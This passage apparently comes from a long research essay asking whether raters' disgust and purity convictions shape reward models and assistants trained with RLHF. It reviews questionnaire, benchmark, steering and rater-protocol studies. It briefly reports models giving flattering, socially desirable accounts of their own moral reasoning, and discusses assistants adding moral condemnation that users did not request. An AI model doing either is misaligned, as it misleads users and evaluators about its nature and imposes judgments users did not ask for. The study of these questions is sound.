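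But B also condemns the family, and A doesn't. If most answers that mention degradation also condemn someone, it will be hard to separate a reward for purity from a reward for sternness with the regression. A better test would compare B with an answer that condemns the family just as firmly for a different reason, such as disloyalty to the dog.

The other difficulty is the marking. Revel and colleagues warn that different language models can disagree about whether a text has a feature, and purity seems to be especially hard. When GPT-4o marked Reddit posts as purity in the study of AI-generated images, human coders agreed only 31% of the time. In a regression on one yes-or-no feature, errors unrelated to the score multiply the estimated imprint by:

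P(purity present | marked) − P(purity present | not marked)

With marking as poor as GPT-4o's, a true imprint of 1 point would be measured as 0.31 points at most, so a small estimate would not show that the reward model's scores are unaffected by purity. People would need to do the marking, or at least correct it.

### Opinions, stereotypes and moral benchmarks

*Reward Model Perspectives* tested reward models' social and moral leanings more broadly. It had seven reward models score every possible answer to questions from American opinion surveys, converted the scores into percentages, and compared them with the answers of 60 demographic groups. The ranking of groups by how well they matched was similar across models, with an average rank correlation of 0.67. The best matches were people from the American South and people with less formal education.

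The South is unusually religious, so this result could reflect purity values, but part of the match could also come from how scores are converted to percentages. The conversion depends on how widely a model's scores are spread. Two answers scored 0 and 0.1 become 48% and 52%, while answers scored 0 and 5 become 1% and 99%. A reward model with tightly bunched scores will therefore resemble whichever group's opinions are most evenly divided, whatever that group's values are.

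The study also found that adding a description of the user to the prompt doesn't easily change a reward model's leanings. Asking a model to answer as a member of some group hardly changed how well it matched that group, and often made the match worse. On questions designed to expose stereotypes, the models did worse for disabled people than for some other groups. This fits Nussbaum's worry about the targets of disgust, but it has many other possible explanations.

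*Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (Ghazaryan and Dönmez, 2026) extends the usual tests of reward models to bias, safety, morality and ethical reasoning. It covers 27 models and examines five closely. In the morality test, each model scored two actions in the same situation, one that followed a social norm and one that broke it, without being given the norm. The five models scored the norm-following action higher in 88% to 95% of pairs. The benchmark has no category for purity, so these figures don't show whether the models do better or worse on norms about sex, food or the body.

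The bias results suggest that such a category would need subdivisions. One widely used reward model scored the stereotypical sentence higher in about 51% of pairs overall, which looks neutral. But it scored the stereotype higher in 64% of pairs about gender and 58% of pairs about occupations, and the opposite sentence higher in 57% of pairs about race and 60% of pairs about religion. An average purity score could similarly be near zero if a model penalised frank answers about sex but rewarded frank answers about illness.

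Prompt wording also made a large difference. On one set of properly matched moral questions, a 70-billion-parameter model chose correctly 39% of the time with the researchers' standard prompt and 99.6% when the prompt included an instruction. Results from a single format, such as one-word answers, are therefore weak evidence about purity.

Ghazaryan and Dönmez also found that a reward model's base family was a better predictor than its rank on a standard benchmark of whether it avoided racial and religious stereotypes. Higher-ranked models were more likely to avoid them, but this relationship disappeared among models from the same base family.

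### Preference labels from language models

Developers can also have a language model choose the better response (reinforcement learning from AI feedback). No rater reads about the dog, so no rater's disgust can affect the label. But the judging model learned from text written by people, many of whom presumably found such acts revolting and wrote that they were wrong. If the model picked up that association, it might choose B every time, and the label would reflect the disgust of writers who never saw either response.

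There is good evidence that language models can learn everyday moral judgments from pretraining text. In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models*, Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei (2026) had four base models label moral statements as true or false without any human labels. Their method searches for labels that are consistent with one another and that the model can easily predict from the rest of the set. On 2,024 statements about matters such as whether it is polite to quit a job without notice, the labels matched crowdworkers' judgments at least 81% of the time for every model. Models trained further on these labels did about as well as models trained on human labels.

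Some of the test statements may have appeared in the models' training data, which would make the task easier, and the study didn't separate out disgusting acts. But if base models can reproduce crowdworkers' judgments about quitting a job, they can probably reproduce some of people's judgments about eating a pet. In a separate test of whether models affirmed the same rights for everyone, the method reduced errors least for religion, sexual orientation and gender identity, which often attract purity judgments.

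A developer could tell the judging model to separate harm from distaste, and it might well do so more consistently than tired annotators would. If it fails to separate them, the error could be worse than a human one, because the same bias would affect every label.

An AI judge may also share its leanings with the base model of the reward model it is training. In Revel and colleagues' study, the reward model scored the rejected response higher in 26% of the pairs, even though it had trained on them. GPT-4 Turbo also judged which responses were more helpful and harmless. It agreed with the human label 86% of the time where the reward model had agreed with that label both before and after training on the dataset, but only 34% of the time where the reward model had disagreed both times. Both figures exclude the many pairs on which GPT-4 Turbo had no preference.

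The researchers suspect that the two models learned similar ideas of helpfulness and harmlessness from similar text, though many of the disputed human labels may just have been careless. If the researchers are right, AI labels would tend to reinforce any lean toward purity in the base model, whereas labels from people without that lean might correct it.

### The missing experiment

Researchers can't study how raters affect reward models without knowing who the raters were. According to *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* (2026), public preference datasets rarely contain detailed information about raters. PRISM is an exception, linking people's choices to facts such as their age, education and religion. Religion could be a rough proxy for purity convictions, since Atari and colleagues found the two closely correlated, but it would be a poor measure of disgust.

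Another approach is to use raters' choices to estimate how much weight they give purity. *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) describes each rater's reward for a response as a weighted sum of six features, one for each foundation in the MFQ-2. A rater who kept choosing responses that appealed to purity would get a large purity weight, but the weight wouldn't explain why the rater favoured them.

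Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) came closest to running the experiment that is needed, in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*. They had 1,095 people in the United States and Germany rate responses to prompts about gender, then trained separate copies of seven language models on ratings from different groups. Models trained on liberals' ratings scored about 5 percentage points higher for emotional awareness than those trained on conservatives' ratings. Models trained on women's ratings produced answers that were about 3.5 points less toxic than those from models trained on men's.

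So differences between raters can survive training, though these were small. Their direction is also hard to predict. Conservatives had rated the responses as more emotionally aware than liberals had, yet training on their ratings produced less emotionally aware models. Ali and colleagues trained the language models directly on people's judgments, without a separate reward model, and did not measure disgust. An experiment on disgust could go as follows:

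1. Researchers give prospective raters questionnaires on disgust sensitivity, purity, religion and politics, and measure how harshly they rate ordinary comments. They form one group high in disgust sensitivity and one group low in it, matched as closely as possible on everything else.
2. Both groups compare the same pairs of responses under the same instructions. Some pairs are about disgusting but harmless acts, such as the dog dinner. Others are about acts that are equally odd but less disgusting, such as burying the dog in a business suit, and the rest are about illness, bodies and ordinary requests.
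3. The researchers train one reward model on each group's labels, using the same base model, settings and number of labels. They repeat this with different random starting points and with a second base model.
4. They compare the score gap r(B) − r(A) in the two reward models on new prompts.
5. They train an assistant with each reward model and compare the answers.

Using the same base model for both groups controls for the leanings that reward models inherit from it. If the base model contributes b to the score gap, the high and low groups contribute h and l, and these contributions simply add, then the difference between the two reward models is (b + h) − (b + l) = h − l, which doesn't depend on b. The second base model is included because the contributions may not simply add.

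The researchers would also need to know how much two reward models differ by chance. They could split the same raters at random into two groups, train a model on each group's labels and repeat this several times. A difference between the high and low groups would suggest more than chance only if it were larger than most of the differences between random groups.

A fairly small study could detect a difference in the labels. Suppose the sensitive raters chose B 60% of the time and the others 50%. To have an 80% chance of detecting this difference, the study would need about 384 independent labels from each group on pairs like the dog case. If each rater judged 20 such pairs, and labels from the same rater had a correlation of 0.1, the design effect would be 2.9, so each group would need about 56 raters. The expected difference in the reward models' score gaps would be ln(0.6 / 0.4), or about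 0.41.

Training the reward models would cost much more. With only a few thousand labels, both reward models might stay so close to the base model that they looked alike even though their raters differed. Christian and colleagues used at least 13,000 comparisons, and the base models' leanings were still strong.

Even a clear difference could come from the sensitive raters' settled opinions rather than from disgust they felt while rating. To separate the two, the researchers could extend the ginger test by randomly giving sensitive raters ginger or a placebo and training a separate reward model on each group's labels.

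## What the moral profiles of finished models show

Companies rarely release their preference data, but anyone can question a finished assistant, and many researchers have given language models the questionnaires that psychologists use on people. Many assistants score lower on purity than people do, whereas one might expect high scores if raters' disgust passed freely through training. The results depend heavily on how researchers ask the questions.

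### Scores on questionnaires

In an early test, Abdulhai, Serapio-Garcia and colleagues (2023), in *Moral Foundations of Large Language Models*, asked versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 and Google's PaLM each MFQ question 50 times and took the most common answer. They then compared each model with nine groups of people, divided by sample and politics, by adding up how far its five scores were from each group's averages. Four of the five models were closest to a group of conservatives, who weight purity more heavily than liberals do.

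Delphi, a research model released in 2021, is more relevant to raters because its developers trained it directly on 1.7 million moral judgments from crowdsourced datasets. In *Does Moral Code Have a Moral Code?*, Fraser, Kiritchenko and Balkır (2022) had to adapt the MFQ because Delphi agreed with every statement and every rewording. They scored it partly on how consistently it rejected mild contradictions. Its purity score was lower than its scores for care, fairness and authority. Yet Delphi labelled as wrong all five harmless but disgusting acts they tried, including a family eating its dead dog. So a model can have a fairly low purity score and still label as wrong the acts for which disgust would matter most.

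Kirgis used short descriptions of wrongdoing that a nationally representative sample of Americans had rated. One purity violation was a man having sex with a frozen chicken before cooking it. Twenty-one models from six companies rated each act from 0 (not at all wrong) to 4 (extremely wrong). On average, their ratings were higher than the Americans' for violations of care, fairness and liberty, and lower for violations of loyalty, authority and purity. The gap was largest for loyalty.

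For almost every company, the larger and more capable models were further from the human profile. Kirgis describes them as giving less weight to foundations like loyalty and authority and more to care, fairness and liberty. This description doesn't mention purity, so the study is weak evidence that more capable models give less weight to purity.

In *Analyzing the Ethical Logic of Eight Large Language Models*, Neuman, Coleman and Shah (2025) asked eight assistants, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, to rank the five foundations by ethical importance. All eight put purity last. A common reason was that people can use the language of contamination to stigmatize outsiders, which is close to Nussbaum's argument.

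In *Steering LLMs' Responses Towards Moral Foundations on the Norwegian MFQ-30*, Andersen and Dichas (2026) compared the purity scores of six downloadable models with those of 1,282 Norwegians. On a scale from 6 to 36, the Norwegians averaged 20.0, with a standard deviation of 5.0. Google's Gemma 4 scored close to that average, but Qwen3-14B scored 26.7, about 1.3 standard deviations above it. *AI Through the Human Lens* (2025) reports purity scores of 2.93 for a DeepSeek model, 3.30 for Llama 3.3 and 3.68 for Mixtral, all above the midpoint of a scale from 0 to 5.

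The Norwegian study also gives a reason to distrust such numbers. Three of the six models failed an attention check of two questions with obvious answers. A fourth passed 99% of the time when 1 was the low end of the scale but only 30% of the time when 1 was the high end, so it was probably responding to the digits more than to their meaning. Some of the models that failed had average scores close to people's because they gave middling answers to everything.

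### Judging principles and judging acts

A model that ranks purity last as a principle may still judge impure acts harshly. In *Do large language models rank moral values?*, Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026) had five models choose the worse of two acts that violated different principles. Their seven principles included liberty and split care into physical and emotional harm. Averaged over all the choices, four of the models had a consistent ranking. GPT-5.2 and Gemini ranked purity violations second-worst, and DeepSeek and Grok ranked them third-worst. Models from the same four companies had ranked purity last when Neuman and colleagues asked about principles.

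This is compatible with Kirgis's results. Suppose people rate a purity violation 3.5 out of 4 and a loyalty violation 2.0, while a model rates them 3.2 and 1.2. The model rates both violations less harshly than people do, but it still rates the purity violation as much worse than the loyalty violation.

The averages also hide a lot of instability. Wasson and colleagues gave each model choices at six levels of severity and presented each pair of acts in both orders. Swapping the order changed the pattern of choices in 26 of 30 comparisons. At one level of severity, Grok treated purity violations as the second-worst of the seven types in one order and the least bad in the other. Purity shifted more than any other principle. If training had given these models a firm aversion to impurity, one would expect steadier choices about it, though their choices about most other principles were unsteady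 too. The researchers turned reasoning off and read each choice from the first token (a word or part of a word) that the model would produce, so a model that reasons before answering might be steadier.

*MM-MoralBench* (Yan, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tested more than 20 models that can interpret images, using pictures with speech bubbles that help make the wrongdoing clear. The models generally did better on care than on purity. GLM-4.1V-9B, for example, scored 71% on care and 50% on purity. Yan and colleagues attribute the gap to alignment training, which they say favours care and fairness. But their scores combine three tasks, including naming the foundation that an act violates. A model could therefore lose marks on purity by classifying a disgusting act as harmful, as Gray's group thinks people do.

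### What a low score leaves open

Suppose assistants do value purity less than the average American. Raters' views could still have passed into them. Write B for the base model's purity score, R for the raters' average, and t for how far training moves the model from B toward R, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (all the way):

score = (1 − t) × B + t × R

A researcher who knows only a model's final score can't tell how much the raters influenced it. On a scale from 1 to 5, a final score of 2.5 could come from raters who average 2.5 and pass on their views completely, from a base model at 3 and raters at 2 who move it halfway to their view (t = 0.5), or from a base model at 2.5 and raters who had no influence.

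Raters may well give little weight to purity. Fraser and colleagues cite research showing that workers on Mechanical Turk, a crowdwork site that supplied some of Delphi's judgments, are younger, better educated and more likely to be Democrats than the American population. If the people who rate chat assistants are similar, a model's low purity score might accurately reflect their views.

Designers' written rules are another possible cause. Purity is not among the five values in OpenAI's Model Spec, and a model trained to avoid stigmatizing people might give the reason Neuman and colleagues were given. Kirgis found that models from the same company tend to have similar profiles. The similarity could come from the company's rules, but also from its raters or training text.

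Rules can also raise a model's purity score. In Kirgis's study, models that judged violations of care more harshly tended to judge violations of purity more harshly too. Kirgis attributes this to every company's efforts to prevent toxic output. A high purity score could therefore come from caution about offensive content, even if the raters felt no disgust.

Training can make an assistant rarely express a reaction that many of its raters share, so questioning the finished assistant can miss it. Suppose 40% of raters prefer response B (the dog dinner was degrading) and 60% prefer response A (it harmed nobody). B's Bradley-Terry score is then lower than A's by about 0.41, since ln(0.4 / 0.6) ≈ −0.41. If the assistant starts out giving the two responses equally often and is trained with a penalty strength of 0.1, as in the earlier examples, the odds of B become exp(−0.41 / 0.1), or about 0.017,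 and the assistant gives B less than 2% of the time.

### Questionnaire answers and behaviour

All of this assumes that a questionnaire measures roughly the same thing in a model as in a person. A result from Abdulhai and colleagues casts some doubt on that. They looked for the instruction that would most raise GPT-3's purity score relative to its other scores, and the best one they found was "You believe that some people are more important than others," which has no obvious connection with disgust, contamination or religion.

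They then asked GPT-3 to donate to the charity Save the Children. It gave $112 on average with the purity instruction and $93 with no instruction. When they told it it was politically conservative, it gave $24, although conservatives put more weight on purity and, according to research the paper cites, donate more than liberals. So the instructions changed the model's behaviour, but not in a way anyone could have predicted from research on people.

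A short instruction can also change the scores. In the Norwegian study, telling the models to answer as an ordinary Norwegian survey respondent reduced their squared distance from the human profile by 44% to 77%. This distance accounts for how much people vary on each foundation and how the foundations are related. Companies often give their assistants hidden instructions, so an assistant's purity score may partly reflect text that a developer could quickly change.

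Neuman and colleagues warn that models may describe themselves in socially desirable terms. Their eight models attributed most of their own moral reasoning to the highest stages of a well-known scale of moral development and placed much of humanity lower. Putting purity last might be another example of this flattering self-description. Kirgis also cites work by Nunes and colleagues, who gave models both the MFQ and the descriptions of wrongdoing and found the answers inconsistent.

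Assistants' refusals of harmless requests about sex or taboo subjects would probably be better evidence than any of these findings, but none of the studies examined them. A researcher could ask for a love scene between married adults, a comic poem about excrement, or a short story about the family and its dog. A refusal would be hard to interpret, though, because companies may restrict sexual content for legal or commercial reasons.

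What the assistant adds when it does help might be more informative. An assistant that writes the dog story and then calls the meal degrading has made a purity judgment that the user didn't request. If it does this more often for the dog dinner than for an equally strange but less disgusting act, such as burying the dog in a business suit, that would suggest that the disgusting content matters, though it wouldn't show where the assistant learned the judgment.

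### Before and after post-training

Comparing a model before and after post-training can rule out some other explanations for its moral profile. Post-training is everything a developer does to turn a base model into an assistant, including RLHF. If a model valued purity more after post-training than before, the base model alone couldn't explain the change.

Abdulhai and colleagues compared two versions of GPT-3. They believed OpenAI had trained the later one with human feedback. They concluded that the later version was further from people, and suggested that this training was the reason. But in their figures, it was further from only three of the nine groups, closer to five and equally far from one. The three it moved away from were all moderates or conservatives, so it may have drifted from conservative values more than from people in general. Because the distances combine all five foundations,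 they don't show what happened to purity.

Abdulhai and colleagues also warn that models trained this way answer the questionnaire very confidently, which makes their answers harder to compare with the range of answers people give.

The best evidence on purity from before and after post-training is about how models represent it, not whether they endorse it. Yu and colleagues found that post-training made purity stand out more in one model and less in another, which counts against the idea that post-training always strengthens or always weakens purity.

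Post-training also mixes raters' choices with example answers, written rules and sometimes labels from other models. To isolate the raters' influence, a developer would have to give the same test to copies of the model saved just before and just after it trained on the raters' preferences.

### Adding emotion to the prompt

In *Do Emotions Influence Moral Judgment in Large Language Models?*, Mohammad Saim and Tianyu Jiang tested whether emotional language changes a model's moral judgments. From a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, they chose 4,678 situations on which opinion was divided. They made two new versions of each by adding an emotion, as in "Feeling remorse, I am buying a purebred puppy." Seven models rated the acceptability of each version from 1 to 7.

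Saim and Jiang also used 1,008 claims about what someone deserves, in groups of four similar claims, two reasonable and two unreasonable. They counted how often adding an emotion made a model rate the unreasonable claims higher on average than the reasonable ones.

| Model | Change with positive emotion | Change with negative emotion | Reasonable and unreasonable claims reversed (positive / negative) |
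|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3-8B | +1.21 | −1.15 | 18% / 19% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | +0.92 | −0.52 | 11% / 20% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | +0.79 | +0.12 | 14% / 16% |
| Qwen-3-30B | +0.64 | +0.15 | 3% / 4% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | +0.47 | −0.45 | 7% / 7% |
| GPT-5.1 | +0.12 | −0.24 | 4% / 3% |
| Gemini-3-Flash | −0.12 | −0.17 | 3% / 4% |

The paper's headline figure, reversals in up to 20% of cases, comes from one small model. The figure was 3% or 4% for GPT-5.1 and Gemini. Disgust and anger strongly lowered acceptability, while remorse raised it.

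In these sentences, the person who acted feels the disgust. That feeling is part of the story and may be relevant, because someone who feels remorse presumably knows they did something wrong, and many people would judge them more gently for it. A rater's disgust is a reaction to the story and adds nothing to the facts of the case.

Saim and Jiang report that people showed no such systematic shift, but they tested only four people, on 100 of the situations. Adding a negative emotion changed the four people's average ratings by −0.26, +0.08, +0.31 and +0.85. The mean change is about +0.25, with a 95% confidence interval from roughly −0.5 to +1.0. That interval excludes a shift as large as Qwen-3-8B's, but a shift as large as GPT-5.1's is well within it.

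A model given an emotional prompt may also be acting out the emotion because the prompt asks for it. *Sparks of Rationality* (Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways of inducing emotion: describing it in the prompt, and adding a pattern associated with it to the model's internal activity. With fear in the prompt, a Qwen model almost never gambled, even when the odds were good. The researchers illustrate this kind of response with an example in which the model concludes that it should gamble but declines because the user wants it to show fear. Changing the internal activity had smaller and less reliable effects, but they looked more like the effects of fear on people.

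Shaw, Hahn and colleagues (2026), in *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?*, came closer to the experiments on incidental disgust. They collected 30 short texts and 30 images, divided equally into pleasant, neutral and unpleasant. The unpleasant ones included a description of a foul smell and a picture of garbage. They removed anything extreme enough to excuse bad behaviour, then put each text or image before an unrelated moral question.

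When one option was clearly right, unpleasant texts lowered a small Llama model's probability of choosing it by about 30 percentage points. Unpleasantness probably caused little of this drop. No model's probability was more than 9 points lower after unpleasant texts than after neutral ones, so neutral texts must also have lowered the Llama model's probability by at least 20 points. The evidence for an effect of unpleasantness is stronger when models judged other people's conduct, where a small Gemma model's probability of answering "wrong" was 53 points higher after unpleasant texts than after neutral ones. With longer, more complicated stories from Reddit, the shifts had no consistent direction across models, and GPT-4.1 was less sensitive than the small models.

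Neither study traces its effect to raters. Shaw and colleagues suggest that the text used to train base models may often present a bad experience as an excuse for bad behaviour. If so, a model could learn the association before any rater saw its answers. They also compared models before and after instruction tuning (training on examples of following instructions, an early part of post-training). Tuning seemed to increase sensitivity in a Llama and a Qwen model, but not in every model family.

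The human experiments give another reason for doubt, since incidental disgust barely changed people's judgments, if at all, in the large replications. If a bad smell doesn't affect raters' judgments, a model can't easily learn that effect from their ratings. The shifts in small models look more like a weakness in handling irrelevant text than a copy of a human reaction. Shaw and colleagues also don't report results for disgusting texts separately from other unpleasant ones, so disgust may contribute little to their averages.

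### Moral concepts inside models

Yu and colleagues located a direction for each moral foundation in models' internal activity, then added varying amounts of it while the models answered the MFQ-2. In 68 of 70 combinations of model and foundation, the score for that foundation rose or fell roughly in proportion to the amount added. Adding the directions also shifted the models' political answers in line with the link in people between conservatism and purity, loyalty and authority. So these directions help cause the models' answers.

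Post-training changed how much the same push moved the models' answers. The effect became much larger in Mistral and the smaller Llama model, but shrank to between a quarter and a half of its earlier size in all four Qwen models. Differences like these could make one assistant's purity score easier to change than another's, even if the two scores started out equal.

The experiment tested purity rather than disgust, and the stories used to calculate the purity direction differ from the other stories in many ways besides being revolting. To study disgust, a researcher could calculate a separate direction from harmless descriptions of rotten food and dirty drains, remove it from the model, and ask about the dog dinner again. This would be the closest equivalent to giving people ginger. If the model's verdict became milder, something like disgust would have contributed to its earlier verdict,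 though the model could have learned this link from its original training text.

In *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models*, Liga, Yu and Magnini (2026) asked whether models have separate mechanisms for moral judgment. They studied attention heads, the components that carry information from earlier words to later ones, in 14 models. They wrote pairs of phrases that differed by a few words. Some pairs differed morally, such as comforting or mocking a crying child, while others differed in manners, prudence, taste or evidence.

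The attention heads that mattered for moral judgments mattered about as much for other kinds of judgment. When the prompt included the word "morally", these heads had the same share of the total effect on moral pairs as on the other kinds (ratio 1.00, confidence interval 0.92 to 1.07). On a standard ethics test, removing ten of them eliminated 37% to 39% of the difference in how models responded to acceptable and unacceptable conduct, compared with 1% to 3% for ten random heads. The models could nonetheless tell the kinds of judgment apart, agreeing with human annotators 81% to 92% of the time when asked which kind a phrase involved.

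So models seem to use much of the same internal processing to call a mural ugly and a theft wrong. If raters mark down answers because they are unpleasant to read, training might therefore make the model harsher about unpleasant things in general, and lead it to morally condemn even harmless acts. This is conjecture. Liga and colleagues' moral pairs were about harm, fairness, honesty, consent, property and loyalty, not purity. The pattern was also the same before and after instruction tuning, so raters probably didn't create it. A researcher could test the idea by training a model to avoid revolting descriptions, without rewarding any moral verdicts, and then asking it whether the family was wrong to eat its dog.

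## How preference data would be collected under each view

A developer who wants raters to set their disgust aside can tell them to, but brief instructions may not be enough. In *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021) had three groups of 20 people label the same 200 tweets as hateful or not. They measured agreement within each group on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The group asked "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" scored 0.20. The group that used detailed guidelines to decide whether each post met the criteria for hate speech scored 0.78. The third group was also asked about the criteria but got only a short definition, and it scored 0.15. People in that group seem to have fallen back on their own views.

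High agreement shows that raters applied the same standard, but that standard could still come from disgust. Guidelines that called eating a pet degrading would probably produce high agreement too. Good guidelines also take a lot of work to write and learn (Facebook's moderators had 300 pages), and they never cover every case. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) notes that instructions for preference data often leave the criteria vague instead, especially for expert raters, so the reward model has to infer them from raters' choices.

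### Asking separate questions

Someone who agrees with Nussbaum and Kelly could replace "Which response is better?" with three questions, "Could the response lead to harm?", "Is it unpleasant to read?" and "Is its moral reasoning sound?" A rater could then mark response A (the family harmed nobody) as cold and unpleasant but better reasoned than response B (the act was degrading).

People can partly separate how disgusting something is from how wrong it is. In the pilot for *Moral Violations and the Experience of Disgust and Anger*, readers judged highly disgusting stories to be less wrong than stories about moral violations. But *On the limits of the relation of disgust to judgments of immorality* reports that people rated more disgusting events as more immoral, and that much of this link disappeared after controlling for anger. The form should therefore ask about anger too, or raters may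 report it as disgust.

Developers could also ask raters to explain their choices. According to the review *Moral judgment as information processing*, people have difficulty justifying disgust but not anger, so the explanations might expose some labels that rest on disgust alone. They would miss others, because people can invent a harm to justify their disgust, as some of Haidt's interviewees did. *Let Guidelines Guide You* (2024) proposes a stricter version, in which raters record which guideline they applied to each item. Developers could then see when a rater chose a response that no guideline supported.

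A developer could ask raters only for facts, such as whether anyone got hurt, and apply a written rule to reach a verdict, but can't assume that raters would have given the same verdict. *Judging facts, judging norms* (Balagopalan et al., 2023) compared a similar approach with asking raters directly whether each item broke a rule, using simple made-up rules about office clothing, school meals, dogs in apartment buildings and online comments. Models trained on the factual labels gave significantly different verdicts from models trained on the direct judgments.

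Longer forms also take more time. In *JudgmentBench* (2026), the median time was 4.73 minutes for scoring with a detailed rubric and 1.92 minutes for a comparison. Comparisons were also better at identifying the output that researchers had deliberately made better. That test measured general quality, for which an overall impression may be enough. A developer could reserve the long form for sensitive subjects. If it took 4.73 minutes and replaced the usual comparison for 5% of items, total rating time would rise by about 7%.

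### Asking the same question twice

Having raters repeat a comparison later can show whether their choices last, though some instability is normal. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated comparisons of ordinary responses after three days and preferred the same response in 68% of 75 cases. Preferences they had first called slight were less stable.

Suppose a rater chooses B with probability p every time, independently of the previous answer. The probability of giving the same answer twice is:

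p² + (1 − p)²

In the earlier example of a consistent minority, raters with strong purity convictions chose B 95% of the time, so they would repeat their answer about 90% of the time. The others chose B 40% of the time and would repeat their answer 52% of the time, barely more than chance. A second session should therefore make it easy to tell a settled conviction from a passing mood, unless the rater is in the same mood both times.

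*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) recommends repeating 5% to 8% of each rater's items, preferably in another session, with at least 15 to 20 repeats per person. It estimates that repeating 5% of 10,000 labels would add $250 to a $5,000 budget. The paper suggests choosing the repeats at random. If only one prompt in a hundred involved anything disgusting, a rater with 100 repeats would see about one such prompt again, so a developer studying disgust would have to repeat those prompts deliberately.

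Repeats can't easily separate conviction from integral disgust, because someone revolted by the dog dinner on Monday will probably be revolted again on Thursday. Ghafouri and colleagues also recommend showing people the same content in different words, which could help. One version of the story could describe the cooking in detail and the other could mention it briefly. A rater who objects to eating a companion should choose B both times, while a rater who is reacting to the details might choose it only when they are vivid. The developer would have to make sure the details didn't change what the family had done.

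Wording can matter a lot even when disgust isn't involved. Ghafouri and colleagues looked at pairs of requests with the same meaning in Li and colleagues' harm ratings. In 17% of cases, the same person's two scores differed by more than 30 points out of 100. One rater gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's controls and 0 to an equivalent request in different words. In another dataset, PRISM, one person rated an identical exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions, presumably because it contained nothing to judge.

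The paper's appendix suggests that removing the least consistent raters flipped the majority harm label on 11% of prompts, rather than the 18.6% in its best-known result. Ghafouri and colleagues simulated panels of five raters and compared majority labels from all raters with labels from each half. Keeping only the more consistent half flipped the labels on 17 of the 150 prompts, and keeping only the less consistent half flipped 11. The two counts add up to 28, or 18.7%, so the headline figure seems to combine the effects of both filters.

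The researchers measured consistency across prompts on the same theme, not whether a rater gave the same answer twice. They compared how much a rater's scores varied within a theme with how much random selections of that rater's scores varied. By this measure, a rater who condemns every request about sex looks more consistent than one who distinguishes sex education from exploitation, so filtering this way could give blanket reactions more influence. The more consistent half of raters gave harm ratings about 13 points higher on average, though that doesn't show they were reacting indiscriminately.

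Even real consistency over time doesn't show that a judgment is right. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that a rater can interpret a question oddly and do so with perfect consistency. Many segregationists would have condemned interracial marriage every time they were asked. A rater who changes an answer, on the other hand, may have thought of a good objection. A pluralist can use repeated questions to help identify convictions worth counting, but in Kelly's view a conviction that rests on disgust remains unsupported however often the rater repeats it.

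### Recruiting for variety

Someone who thinks purity judgments carry information would want raters with different moral outlooks, and enough of them to see how opinion divides. If 30% of people prefer B, a developer needs about 81 independent raters to estimate that share to within 10 percentage points with 95% confidence. At 50 cents a label, this costs about $40 per comparison, compared with $2.50 for a panel of five. Röttger and colleagues mention a study that recruited 641 people to judge toxicity but had them label only 15 examples. A developer could afford 81 raters per comparison for a few hundred contested prompts, but probably not for a whole training set.

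A less demanding option is to learn how each rater differs from the rest. *Learning Moral Diversity* (Ren, Mitchell and Roughan, 2026) tested this on about 35,000 tweets, on which 23 trained annotators had marked the moral foundations expressed. The paper compared a standard classifier, which makes one prediction per tweet, with a version that also learned each annotator's labelling patterns. It scored both by F1, which combines the share of a model's labels that are correct with the share of true labels it finds. Modelling annotators individually raised F1 by about 19 points for language that upheld or violated purity, and by about 10 points for care.

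The annotators labelled tweets rather than comparing responses. They marked whether a tweet expressed a concern with purity, not whether they shared it or felt disgusted, so the result shows only that people differ in predictable ways about what counts as purity. The score for authority also improved, by about 20 points, so the gain isn't specific to purity. Some of the gain came from how readily each annotator used each label. A much smaller model that learned only this achieved more than a third of the improvement for purity, measured on a related average.

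Ren and colleagues also found that the best model for predicting individual annotators' labels was worse than the standard model at predicting the combined label. They attribute this partly to having the model predict how annotators would label tweets unlike any those annotators had seen. A developer with one assistant and many users would have the same problem, because good predictions for each rater don't determine how to combine them.

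Another reason for pluralists to change the form is that a rater who must choose between A and B can't report that both are acceptable. In *Hidden Consensus* (Chua, Lee and colleagues, 2026), 20 Malaysians judged AI responses to 107 prompts about matters such as religion, language and work. Three people saw each prompt with three responses, marked each response as acceptable or not, and briefly explained why. For 79% of prompts, two or more responses were each acceptable to at least two of the three people. Chua and colleagues argue that forcing people to pick a winner may create the agreement it appears to measure.

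Participants accepted 65% of all the responses. If they had accepted responses at random at that rate, about 80% of prompts would have had two or more majority-approved responses. The 79% figure therefore shows that participants were willing to accept most answers, not that the answers expressed rival cultural outlooks. The participants' written reasons are better evidence of rival outlooks. Some accepted an answer because it took a local proverb as a gentle invitation, although the most popular answer treated the proverb more practically.

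The objection to forced choices doesn't depend on the exact figure. A rater who finds two answers acceptable must still choose one, and may choose whichever is less unpleasant to read. With Chua and colleagues' format, a rater could accept A, reject B, and also accept a compromise saying that the family injured nobody but some people would still think the meal wrong.

### Giving each rater six weights

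*Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment*, by Rachel Freedman of the University of California, Berkeley, combines individual modelling with an explicit vote. Each response gets a score from −2 to 2 on each foundation in the MFQ-2, for how strongly it upholds or rejects that concern. Each rater gets a weight for each foundation, estimated from the rater's choices. The reward for response i according to rater n is:

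R(n, i) = w(n, care) × φ(i, care) + … + w(n, purity) × φ(i, purity)

Here w is the rater's weight, φ is the response's score, and the sum covers all six foundations. Suppose response A scores +1 for care and −1 for purity, B scores +2 for purity, and the compromise, D, scores +1 for both. All other scores are zero. The weights below are Freedman's averages for present-day progressives and conservatives.

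| Rater | Care weight | Purity weight | Reward for A | Reward for B | Reward for D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Progressive | 1.2 | −0.6 | 1.8 | −1.2 | 0.6 |
| Conservative | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 1.4 | 1.5 |

Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the progressive would choose B over A about 5% of the time and the conservative about 79%. The weights show this difference, which pooling their choices would hide.

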